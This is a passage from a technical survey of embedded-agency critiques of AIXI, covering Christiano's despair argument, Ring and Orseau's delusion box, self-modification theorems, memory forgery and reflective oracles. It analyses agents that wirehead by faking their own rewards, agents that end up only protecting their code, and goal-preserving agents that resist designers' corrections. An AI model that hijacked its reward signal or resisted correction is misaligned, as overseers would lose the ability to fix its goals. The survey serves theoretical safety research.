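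From AIXI's side of the boundary, the world did not change at step 718. The robot was always in the environment where $a_1$ works for 718 steps and then stops. Until then, AIXI had not seen the part that distinguishes it from A. The specialist likewise says that the true hypothesis stays the same throughout.

A theorem that Veness and colleagues adapt from Hutter's work limits what the surprise can cost. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $K(\mu)$ the length in bits of its shortest description, and $h_k$ the history before cycle $k$. Then for any sequence of actions and any number of cycles $n$,

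$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{e_k}\big(\mu(e_k\mid h_k a_k)-\xi(e_k\mid h_k a_k)\big)^2\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2$$

The left side is the expected total squared difference between AIXI's predictions and the true probabilities. The number 718 takes about 10 bits to encode. If the whole modification takes 30 bits, it raises the limit on total error by at most 30 × 0.69, or about 21. Predicting the wrong percept with certainty adds 2 to the squared error, so the increase allows about ten such mistakes over the robot's life. The theorem doesn't limit when the mistakes occur or how much reward the robot loses from them, and a single mistake at the edge of a cliff might destroy the robot.

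The specialist's reply also weakens Rob's complaint that AIXI can foresee its actions being garbled but never its mind. Suppose a magnet would freeze the chip and leave the robot motionless. A program can represent this by ignoring every action it receives after the magnet and printing what a motionless robot would see. AIXI would still wrongly assume that it will go on choosing, but this error would not affect its decision. It would correctly value walking past the magnet, and would stay away if a motionless robot receives less reward.

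Memory loss is harder to fit into the scheme. Suppose the magnet erases the last hundred cycles from the chip's record and the chip then continues as before. The robot now does whatever AIXI would do with the shorter record. To predict this, a program would have to run AIXI on that record, which is impossible because AIXI is uncomputable. So ordinary damage can violate the specialist's condition that the tampering must be a computable change to the actions.

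The specialist accepts that AIXI could not understand an incomputable change and adds that no computable agent could either. This is true, but a real machine is computable, and so is the damage to it. An engineer with a bigger computer could predict what an AIXItl would do after losing a hundred cycles of memory. The AIXItl itself could not, because the calculation would have to include AIXItl, and AIXItl exceeds its own limits on length and time. It could only approximate its damaged self with something simpler. The specialist's argument therefore answers the objection about fixed channels, at least for computable interference, but it answers the objection about an overwritten policy only when the altered machine behaves simply enough for a program in the mixture to imitate.

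The specialist's argument about self-improvement has a similar gap. The specialist says that a chip that computes the uncomputable needs no upgrade, and that AIXI could learn to improve the rest of its robot. This works for the ideal agent, but for a machine that approximates AIXI, faster processors and more memory are the upgrades most worth having.

On rewards, the specialist agrees with Bensinger that AIXI might learn to seize its reward signal, and compares this to humans taking drugs. The designer would have to train AIXI much as a parent brings up a child, using early punishments and some deception to discourage dangerous experiments. Eventually AIXI would settle on a view of the world that fits what it has seen, even if actions it never tried would have proved that view wrong. AIXI is not guaranteed to eventually behave near-optimally in every environment, and the specialist calls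 this a blessing because it leaves room for such control. The control might still be very hard to maintain over long periods. The specialist is also treating a weakness of AIXI as a learner as a safety feature, which is awkward for anyone who also wants AIXI to define optimal behaviour.

### Incomplete self-knowledge

The specialist concedes that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings but, like Bensinger, suspects that no agent can, perhaps for reasons related to Gödel's theorems. An agent can, however, learn how its observations and rewards depend on what it has seen and done, as AIXI does.

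Another AIXI specialist, whose comments Bensinger posted under *The Problem with AIXI*, called the dialogue good philosophy but thought it relevant only to an AIXI far beyond human intelligence. A robot running AIXI could observe parts of its body and build a model good enough for thinking about changes to itself. It could not model itself or another AIXI perfectly, but the specialist expected its approximations to keep improving. Children, too, begin with a view of the world centred on themselves and gradually find an objective one more useful.

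The theorems don't support that expectation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that they don't apply to an AIXI whose environment contains another AIXI, because no such environment is in the mixture. AIXI might still predict its counterpart well, since an opponent that settled into a simple routine, such as always choosing the same move, would be easy to learn.

Hutter told the Lex Fridman Podcast that, like Leike, he sees strong signs in known physics that the universe is computable. If so, it contains no true AIXI, and the case of two AIXIs never arises. But the agent doing the learning would be an approximation with a narrower range of hypotheses. The coverage argument requires an uncomputable agent outside a computable world.

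### Deferring to a better predictor

Xia argues that AIXI would make up for any such shortfall by deferring to any naturalized reasoner that predicts better. Xia adds that a large enough AIXItl would contain a copy of Rob thinking about AIXItl. Rob replies in *The Problem with AIXI* that access to an expert doesn't help an agent that can't tell when to trust it, since simpler programs may fit the past equally well.

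How much this matters depends on the agent's experience. Suppose a naturalistic program competes with a shorter one that omits the rule for hardware changes. The shorter program has more weight until the programmers follow Xia's suggestion and put a magnet on fuse #32, which slows the robot's right arm. The shorter program did not predict the slowdown, so the agent rules it out.

Other rivals will be right about the fuse but wrong about the next component. A program that treats each component as a special case gets longer with each new one, while a program that models how the circuits work does not. After enough varied experience, the naturalistic program should therefore be shorter. This makes Rob's claim that a simpler rival will always be available doubtful for kinds of damage that the agent can survive and study. The claim is more plausible for changes that have no mild version to learn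 from.

Even when deference works, AIXI adopts only the naturalized reasoner's predictions. That reasoner might also choose better, for instance by recognizing that an identical machine will make the same choice it does. AIXI would still choose by its own formula, so even if it can think anything a computable agent can think, as Xia claims, it might not act as well as that agent.

### Christiano's despair argument

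The coverage argument assumes that AIXI benefits from learning how the physical world works. The computer scientist Paul Christiano had argued in 2011, in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, that this knowledge could ruin it. He imagines a machine that approximates AIXI inside an indestructible box, where anvils can't harm it. An input wire brings in its percepts, and an output wire carries its actions to the outside world. Christiano assumes that the universe's laws and starting conditions have a short description, which the machine can discover.

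He compares two models that the machine might learn. In the control model, the machine's actions set the voltage on the output wire, and physics determines everything else. In the spectator model, physics determines everything, including that voltage, because the machine is a physical object whose circuits produce it. The spectator model receives the machine's actions as input, but its predictions don't depend on them.

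Both models predict the machine's percepts perfectly, and no experiment can tell them apart. If the machine sends an unusual signal to test the spectator model, the model predicts that signal too, since the machine's circuits produced it. Checking whether the wire is intact, as a commenter suggested, wouldn't show which model is right, because with an intact wire both are right about everything that happens. They disagree only about what would have happened if the machine had acted differently. AIXI's guarantees don't settle this disagreement, because they don't cover actions it never takes.

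The machine then weighs the two models by simplicity. The control model must specify which wire the actions go to and when, which Christiano supposes takes 10,000 bits. An analogy from Hutter's interview makes such a figure less strange. A library of all possible 500-page books contains almost no information, because a short program can print all of it, but a selection from it may contain a lot. Likewise, singling out one wire in a universe with simple laws may take a long description. Both models must locate the input wire, but the spectator model doesn't have to specify the output wire. It therefore gets nearly all the weight, and the machine concludes that its choices change nothing.

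Christiano did not expect the machine to give up. A model in which actions make no difference cannot favour one action over another, so other models decide what the machine does. He describes one in which the machine's actions have no effect unless it sends the sequence 0011011000111010100, which brings a large reward. This password model is silly but much simpler than the control model, so the machine would try the password. When nothing happened, it would move on to another. If the machine somehow accepted the control model, Christiano thought it would have the usual problem of not caring what happens to its hardware.

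Wyeth replied in the comments many years later, objecting mainly that AIXI does not have to explain its own actions, since Hutter's formalism gives them to every program as input. He argues that as long as the robot's movements match AIXI's record of its choices, that record explains the movements more simply than any account of the circuits could.

This reply is right about AIXI itself, but it needs another step. The input adds nothing to the control model's length, but connecting it to the right wire takes the 10,000 bits that Christiano counted. The spectator model avoids those bits only if it can compute the machine's actions from physics. No program can compute AIXI's policy, so a spectator model of a true AIXI would have to store the actions or guess them. Once the agent has sent more than about 10,000 unpredictable bits down the wire, reading them from the input takes fewer bits overall.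 The spectator model remains a threat if the agent's choices settle into a pattern that a short program can reproduce.

But Christiano's machine is an approximation, and its circuits are computable. When a commenter objected that such a machine could not simulate itself, he answered that he couldn't simulate himself either and still believed that physics explains his behaviour. He thought the machine's ignorance might protect it. It can easily check that the output wire carries the actions it chose, but it has time to check only a few of the spectator model's predictions, so it might give the control model more weight. He thought this protection was fragile, because the machine might lose it if it could watch even one of the circuits behind its output, or if it knew that an algorithm produced its actions. On this account, the self-knowledge Bensinger wanted an agent to have would make an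 AIXI-like agent worse.

Wyeth also argues that despair would not change what AIXI does. Suppose the spectator model has a weight of 0.999 and predicts 5 points whatever the agent does. The control model has the other 0.001 and predicts 3 points for the left lever and 10 for the right. The expected reward is 4.998 for the left lever and 5.005 for the right, so the agent pulls the right lever, as it would if it were sure of being in control. The spectator model adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice.

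Christiano had already allowed for this, which is why he brought in the password models. A commenter proposed that these would also cancel, because every model that rewards a password has an equally simple counterpart that punishes it. But if a password model takes 50 more bits to specify than the spectator model and the control model takes 10,000 more, the password model outweighs the control model by a factor of $2^{9950}$. The rewards and punishments would then have to balance to nearly 3,000 decimal places before the control model could influence the agent's choice. Wyeth finds Christiano's case for erratic behaviour unconvincing, but cancellation alone does not answer it if Christiano's figures are right. The figure of 10,000 bits is an assumption, which Christiano admitted he had "smuggled in by hypothesis".

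The free input is therefore the better defence, but Wyeth acknowledges two limits. First, it does not protect joint AIXI, which has to predict its own actions and so has a reason to explain them physically. Wyeth and Hutter note that people usually assume this variant fails, but that nobody had proved it. Second, the defence does not apply unchanged when something corrupts the agent's actions on the way to the world. The recorded actions then no longer match the robot's movements, and AIXI can learn from the mismatch that its surroundings affect how reliably its body carries out its actions. Wyeth welcomes this because an agent that learns this has begun to discover that it is part of the world.

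## Repairs that let the environment alter, copy or run the agent

Wyeth's defence keeps AIXI's formula, but other universal-AI researchers began rewriting it in 2011, before Bensinger's posts, so that the environment could alter, copy or run the agent. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring wrote most of the early papers. According to MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), the pair won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize in 2011 and the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea in 2012. Their models expose the agent to the environment one part at a time, starting with its percepts and ending with its computation.

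### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) starts with an agent that can tamper with its own inputs. A device called the delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The box runs this program on the true observation and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves observations unchanged.

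Ring and Orseau compare four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does but differ in their aims. The reinforcement-learning agent tries to collect rewards, like AIXI. The goal-seeking agent tries to obtain observations that satisfy a fixed goal, preferably soon. The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly, and the knowledge-seeking agent tries to obtain observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the environment as possible.

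The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward of 1. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

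$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that could earn 0.5 by honest work will switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent needs less confidence in the box before trying it, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If the real work takes ten actions and the box can fake the result in three observations, the box is worth trying once the probability that it works exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself a sequence that it can always predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing new about the world behind the box from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. However, an agent that seeks only knowledge would be of little use to an operator who wants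 it to keep a warehouse full.

A world with a delusion box in it is an ordinary environment that AIXI's mixture already contains, so the box does not move the boundary between agent and world. Ring and Orseau's arguments therefore support Bensinger's complaint about preference solipsism, but not his complaint about bridge hypotheses. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy much like Mennen's, in which the agent computes utility from its model of the environment instead of from its observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard grants that this requires an accurate model, but answers that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as harming itself by accident.

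### Code that the world can rewrite

In a companion paper from 2011, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the agent rewrite its own code while the environment could only read it. The agent was mortal in that it could turn itself into a program that no longer pursued its aims. Their work led to a thought experiment called the *Simpleton Gambit*, in which the environment offers an agent an enormous reward for replacing itself with a program that can only repeat a default action. A utility maximizer accepts if the offer is genuine and nothing else could earn as much. An agent that accepts because it misjudged the offer gets very little and can no longer do anything about it.

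*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* also allows the environment to write. The agent's code is now a text stored inside the environment, and an infinitely fast device outside the environment executes it. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and a proposal for its next code. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run next, which need not be the code that the agent proposed. Leaving out the weights for time, the agent values action $a$ after history $h$ as

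$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,\,c}\rho(o,c\mid ha)\,\big[\,u(h')+v(h',\,c(h'))\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $c$ is the code that the environment returns, $h'$ is the history extended by this cycle, $u$ is the agent's utility function, and $\rho$ contains its beliefs about the environment. The important term is $c(h')$, the action that the returned code will choose, which replaces the maximum over actions in AIXI's formula.

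This small change removes the assumption that nothing overwrites the policy. An agent that expects a magnet to corrupt its code evaluates what happens afterward by what the corrupted code would do. The change also helps with memory loss. The coverage argument failed there because no program in AIXI's mixture can run AIXI on a shortened record. Now a program in $\rho$ only has to print the code of an altered agent, such as one that ignores the last hundred cycles but is otherwise unchanged. The external device then determines how that agent would act, which is uncomputable. Nothing in the world can damage this device, so the agent's computation is still outside the world even though its code is inside.

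Once the world can rewrite an agent's code, the agent has something to lose by deluding itself. Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets utility 1 in each cycle in which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They compare it with a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box, in a simple case where the code can change only into a "simpleton" that always makes the box output zero. An intact agent sets the box to give a reward of 1 and a simpleton gets 0, so the agent is rewarded exactly when its code is intact. Its best behaviour is therefore the same as the survival agent's, and an operator who built it to do useful work would have a machine that only protects its own code.

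A survival agent may also stop exploring. Suppose action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's code for one cycle and then restore it. Once the agent gives this hypothesis enough weight, it never tries action 0 again, so if the action later became harmless, the agent would not find out.

Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems. Their equivalence between reward and survival covers an agent that already knows its environment and can change in only one way. They think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from agents that have to learn, but they don't prove it.

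### Which agents keep their goals

The theorems came five years later, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). Hutter was one of its four authors, and the paper grew out of a workshop in MIRIx, a programme that MIRI sponsored. It examines Steve Omohundro's claim that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions pursue it too.

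In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action consists of an action in the world and a choice of the agent's next policy or next utility function. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by allowing any such modification at any time. The only restriction on policies is that the agent must pick them by name, and some policies have no name. A policy maps histories to actions, so if the actions included every possible policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself.

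Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. The interface has a bug that allows the agent to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent exploits the bug depends on how it values the future. Suppose that it expects a utility of 0.6 per step from playing well and 0.1 per step from playing carelessly, and that each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A constant utility of 1 is then worth 10 in total. The three value functions in the paper give these results:

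| Value function | Utility used to judge the future | Policy expected to act in the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of exploiting the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the new one | the current one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the current one | the current one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | the current one | the new one | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent exploits the bug because it judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues prove that always switching to the constant function is optimal for such an agent. Afterwards it may play any moves, and at worst it cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score.

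The ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its moves however it modifies itself, so both options look equally good. The theorem for this agent proves that it is indifferent, so it might keep its goal or accidentally replace its policy with a terrible one. Only the realistic agent notices that its modified successor would have no reason to play well. It counts 0.6 for the present move and 0.9 for everything afterwards, and it leaves the bug alone.

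AIXI belongs in the ignorant row. Everitt and colleagues point out that agents with a dualistic world view, in which actions never affect the agent itself, are typically ignorant. Their theorem therefore gives a precise version of the anvil problem, in which the agent neither wants to damage itself nor sees any reason to avoid it.

The crossed wire in the AIXI specialist's reply to Bensinger changes actions only after AIXI has chosen and recorded them. The modification in the 2016 model instead changes which actions the agent chooses, so the record is accurate, the world responds to the recorded actions as it always did, and AIXI has no mismatch to learn from. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that AIXI can learn about damage to its motors but not about changes to the process that makes its choices.

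The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof works one step at a time. If a new policy would do worse after some possible percept, keeping the original policy would have a higher expected value, so adopting the new one cannot be optimal. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves the same way.

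Hibbard had earlier proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent will not modify its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. He thought this condition reasonable, since modification without any gain would be pointless. Everitt and colleagues drop the condition and let the agent break ties in any way. This matters because the ignorant agent goes wrong when there are ties, and Hibbard's result holds for ignorant agents too.

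Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because the realistic value function is the expected original utility with the effects of self-modification included. The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows what each modification will do. A robot that has never seen its own circuit board doesn't know this, and the paper leaves learning about modifications to future work. Only the agent can modify itself in this model, which leaves out changes caused by magnets or hostile programmers. The theorem does not rule out the delusion box either, because an agent could keep its utility function intact and corrupt the chessboard program that supplies its percepts.

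Keeping a goal can be undesirable. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted the agent to learn its values over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove any habit of exploring that lowers its expected utility. The anvil problem goes away in this model, but an agent becomes harder for others to improve as it gets better at protecting itself from bad changes.

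### Memory that the world can rewrite

A damaged agent may have the right code but a false record of its past. Orseau and Ring isolate this case in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) by protecting the code and letting the environment alter only the memory. In each cycle, the environment gives the agent an entire history as its memory, which may be true, shortened or completely invented.

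The agent can detect a forgery only by recomputing what it would have done at each point in the record. If any recorded action differs, the record is false. But an environment can avoid detection by building its forgeries from the agent's real behaviour. For example, it might let the agent's memory grow by ten entries, then erase the last five and change the final observation that remains. The agent continues from there, and every action in its record is one it would have chosen. After 1,000 cycles the environment has tampered about 100 times, and the agent remembers only about 500 cycles. An interrogator could use the same method to ask a question, note the answer, erase the exchange and try a different question.

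A trustworthy watch would reveal the missing cycles, but Orseau and Ring argue that it would not protect every agent from a forged history. In some environments the reinforcement-learning agent stops exploring and settles into behaviour that a program can predict, and the environment can then produce a false, full-length history that matches that behaviour. The knowledge-seeking agent never becomes predictable, so they argue that an environment can fool it only a finite number of times. They acknowledge that they have not ruled out forgeries made by transforming an existing history.

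One theorem shows that an agent may need to act randomly to do well when the environment can alter its memory. Consider an environment with two actions that restores the agent's memory to the same state whenever it gives no reward. It records the agent's second action and from then on gives a reward of 0 for repeating that action and 1 for taking the other. A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it keeps repeating the recorded action and never gets a reward. An agent that flips a coin gets an average reward of 0.5. AIXI never needs to randomize in its own setting, because its record grows with every cycle, so it never faces exactly the same situation twice.

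Orseau and Ring then consider an agent that knows its memory may be false. Such an agent doesn't even know how many cycles have passed, so it needs a probability for finding itself with memory $m$ at some unknown time. For an agent that only observes, they propose

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,U(q)_t=m}\gamma_t$$

The outer sum runs over environments $q$ with prior weights $w_q$. The inner sum adds a weight $\gamma_t$ for every time $t$ at which the environment would produce memory $m$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of $\gamma_t over all times. If the weights $\gamma_t$ are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an environment that always produces $m$ gives it probability 1, and one that produces it only at the fifth step gives it 1/32. An agent that started with equal belief in both should now favour the first by 32 to 1.

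This formalizes the question of where in the world's history the reasoner is, which Bensinger thought AIXI could not represent. But the answer depends on the weights $\gamma_t$, which Orseau and Ring justify only by the need for a finite sum. Adding actions makes the problem harder, because to choose well the agent has to consider what it may have done before, which depends on how it would have chosen then, and it knows neither its past nor its future. Orseau and Ring stop this regress by averaging over all action sequences of each length as if they were equally likely, but they admit that there may be no perfect way to assign the probabilities.

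### Copied and teleported agents

Software can be copied as well as damaged, and AIXI's formula cannot represent copying. It assumes a single sequence of percepts, but copying an agent produces two sequences that continue the same past. Orseau's *The Multi-Slot Framework* and *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, both from 2014, model a world with several places, called slots, in which agents can run. The agent may have to decide whether to be copied into another slot, or whether to undergo a form of teleportation, in which it is copied and one of the two copies is then deleted. Its choice depends on which future experiences the value function counts as the agent's own.

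The weighting can change the agent's decision. Suppose an agent will earn 6 points if it refuses to be copied. If it accepts, the original will earn 4 and the copy 10. An agent that identifies with its present slot compares 4 with 6 and refuses. An agent that gives the original and the copy a weight of one half each expects 7 and accepts. If the copy has weight $w$ and the original has weight $1-w$, accepting is worth $4+6w$, so the agent accepts whenever $w$ is greater than one third.

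Now suppose that the original will be deleted immediately after the copying and earn nothing. With equal weights, the offer is worth 5, so the agent refuses. If all the weight goes to the survivor, the offer is worth 10 and the agent accepts. The agent cannot learn which weighting is correct from anything it could observe beforehand. Afterwards, the survivor remembers having agreed and finds itself in the new slot whichever weighting was used. The designer has to decide what the agent should care about, so a better theory of learning would not help.

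### Environments that run the agent's code

An environment can also run the agent's code without altering it. Samuel Alexander and colleagues studied such "extended environments" in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-Reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An extended environment can simulate the agent and base the agent's percepts on what it would do in situations that never occur.

In one of their examples, the environment takes the agent's history, changes every past reward to zero, and runs a copy of the agent on the edited history. It gives a reward of 1 if the real agent chose the same action as the copy, and −1 if it did not. An agent that learns from rewards in the usual way may do badly, because its past rewards influence its actions and it receives −1 whenever that influence changes its choice. To do well, it would have to work out that its score depends on how it would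 have acted if every past reward had been zero. Alexander and colleagues therefore propose average performance across many extended environments as a measure of how well an agent reflects on itself.

They also tested a modification that makes an agent check whether its recorded actions are ones it would have taken, and take a fixed action if they are not. Orseau and Ring's agent used the same check to look for forged memories. The modification seemed to improve some standard agents' scores in one type of extended environment.

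For a single computable policy, an extended environment is an ordinary program that contains a copy of the policy, and AIXI's mixture already includes that program. But comparing two policies means placing each in a world that contains its own code. AIXI's formula cannot express this comparison because it evaluates every policy in the same set of environments. AIXI also cannot be the agent inside such a program, because no program can run AIXI. In extended environments, actions and percepts still pass through fixed channels, and nothing overwrites the agent.

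Orseau and Ring (2012) had already described, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, an environment that can be constructed for any agent: it detects that agent's code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. So when environments can read code, no reinforcement-learning agent can match every other agent's long-run performance in every environment. A universal standard of performance must therefore either average over environments or exclude ones like this.

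### Space-time embedded intelligence

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* goes furthest in removing the boundary. Orseau and Ring begin with Legg-Hutter intelligence, the average reward that AIXI maximizes. This measure puts no limit on computation, so the agent with the highest score would compute forever without acting. They combine it with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, the criterion of finding the best program that a particular computer can run. Their agent has $\tilde l$ bits of memory and $\tilde t$ computation steps per cycle. In each cycle it outputs an action and the program that will replace it. If it runs out of time, the computer uses default values.

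The next stage is space embedding, which moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary, because the environment can read and write anything in the agent's memory. An outside computer still runs the agent, with no limit on computing time. Space-time embedding removes this computer, so the environment runs the agent by the same laws that govern everything else. No time limit is needed, because a slow program gets less done before the world changes around it.

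The final definition is

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\,\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\,\big]$$

The first line chooses an initial program $\pi_1$ of at most $\tilde l$ bits, the longest the programmers are willing to write. The second line works out what happens to it. At each later time $t$, $\pi_t$ is whatever the agent's part of the world then contains, and $\rho$ gives the probability of those contents, given the earlier ones. The utility function $u$ scores the whole sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ weights each moment. The length limit applies only to $\pi_1$, so the agent may later grow, shrink or spread.

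Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The programmers may fill in one square of the grid, perhaps 100 by 100 cells if $\tilde l$ is 10,000. Some pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 while it survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

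Suppose a glider arrives every five steps. One design calculates the perfect way to dodge it but needs ten steps, so its heart lasts five steps. Another follows a crude rule that works nine times out of ten, and its heart lasts 50 steps on average. The formula ranks the second design higher. AIXI's formula cannot represent this problem, because it assumes the agent finishes thinking before the world changes.

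The agent in this model has lost all three forms of dualism. It has no fixed channels, the hypothesis $\rho$ includes the agent's own computation, and the world can overwrite any part of the agent. But the "arg max" that selects the initial program is still outside the world, because no process inside $\rho$ carries it out. The formula resembles AIXI's with a single decision, in which someone chooses $\pi_1$ once and then watches. The boundary now lies between the world and its programmers. Orseau and Ring write that genuine choice belongs only to whatever defines the initial program, such as the programmers, and that the programmers are also part of the environment.

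Wyeth and Hutter object that the model assumes too little. They grant that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but for that reason they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence. AIXI's assumptions are false of real machines, but they allow proofs that its predictions improve with experience. Those proofs require a growing record, a fixed set of percepts and a predictor that stays the same while it learns. The space-time formula has none of these. It does not imply that the best program will learn, predict or plan, and for some choices of $\rho$ and $u$ the best program is an inert block of cells.

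The objection is persuasive if a theory of intelligence should explain how an agent can succeed. Orseau and Ring instead wanted an equation that states exactly what the builders of a general AI are trying to achieve, and they acknowledge that they greatly lack insight into $\rho$, or the universe we live in. Their formula succeeds as a statement of the problem where AIXI's fails, because it gives the right answer for a machine that can run out of time or be smashed, but it offers much less guidance than AIXI on how to solve the problem.

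The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls the model a better fit for the real world than the traditional framework, then turns to what happens inside the program that the formula selects. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent that approves a change to itself only if it can prove that the change is acceptable. If its rules for reasoning about its successors are too permissive, it may approve obviously bad changes, or put off an important task forever because at each step it can prove that its successor will do the task. If the rules are too strict, it cannot approve even obviously good changes.

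Orseau and Ring's formula avoids this difficulty by scoring programs only on their results. They say the best program will deal with self-reference to whatever extent is optimal for its environment. That is true by definition, but it doesn't help a programmer decide what rules the agent should use for trusting its successors.

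## Repairs that let the agent predict agents like itself

Orseau and Ring put the whole agent inside the world, but their formula no longer implies that the agent learns anything. Another group of repairs keeps AIXI's theory of learning and removes a different part of its dualism by letting the agent's hypotheses include the agent itself. MIRI researchers published the first of these repairs in 2015, and Hutter and his co-authors have since developed the approach, partly in joint papers with MIRI researchers.

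### Why AIXI cannot predict another AIXI

A Bayesian learner can count on learning the true environment only if its prior gives that environment some weight. Suppose that weight is $2^{-20}$. The learner's mixture then gives every history at least $2^{-20}$ times the probability that the true environment gives it. If giving an event half its true probability counts as a loss of one bit, the learner can lose at most 20 bits over its whole life relative to a predictor that knew the environment from the start. If the weight is zero, there is no such limit.

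The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer named this condition a grain of truth in 1993. They studied players who learn each other's strategies while repeating a game, and this learning makes the condition hard to meet. Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors each believe that the other always makes the same move. Each player's best strategy is to watch for a few rounds and then play whatever beats the other's usual move. But a player who follows this strategy doesn't always make the same move, so neither player's prior includes the other's actual strategy. Adding that strategy to both priors changes the best response, which may again be a strategy that neither prior includes.

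To escape this regress, the players need a class of strategies that contains every best response to beliefs about which of its strategies the others are using. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. But this class covers only one known game, whereas AIXI is supposed to learn in any computable environment.

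AIXI has no grain of truth about a world that contains another AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its mixture. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) trace this to a general obstacle, which is that a Solomonoff predictor always needs more computing power than the worlds it predicts. The predictor has to know whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print again. No computer can always determine this, but an imaginary device called a halting oracle could. A halting oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, though, and a predictor that consults one is no longer an ordinary program. A stronger oracle could answer questions about that predictor, but not about a predictor that used the stronger oracle itself. Fallenstein and colleagues called this "a pretty fundamental flaw", since real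 environments contain systems as powerful as the agent.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano got around the obstacle with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The questions are about probabilities, and the oracle may answer some of them at random. These two features avoid the contradiction that would otherwise arise if a program asked the oracle to predict its output and then output the opposite.

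A query consists of a program $M$, an input $x$ and a probability $p$. It asks whether $M$, which may flip coins and consult the oracle, outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. An answer of 1 means yes and 0 means no. The oracle $O$ has to obey two rules:

$$P[M^O(x)=1]>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,x,p)=1$$

$$P[M^O(x)=0]>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,x,p)=0$$

The superscript in $M^O$ means that $M$ can consult $O$. If neither condition on the left holds, the oracle may answer yes or no with any probability.

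Now suppose the contrary program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle returns yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $q$ is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The first rule then requires the oracle always to say yes, which makes $q$ equal to 1.
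- If $q$ is greater than 1/2, the program outputs 0 more than half the time. The second rule then requires the oracle always to say no, which makes $q$ equal to 0.
- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither rule applies, so the oracle may answer by flipping a fair coin, as it does.

Only the last case is consistent. Other thresholds require a biased coin. If the threshold is 0.3, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.7, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

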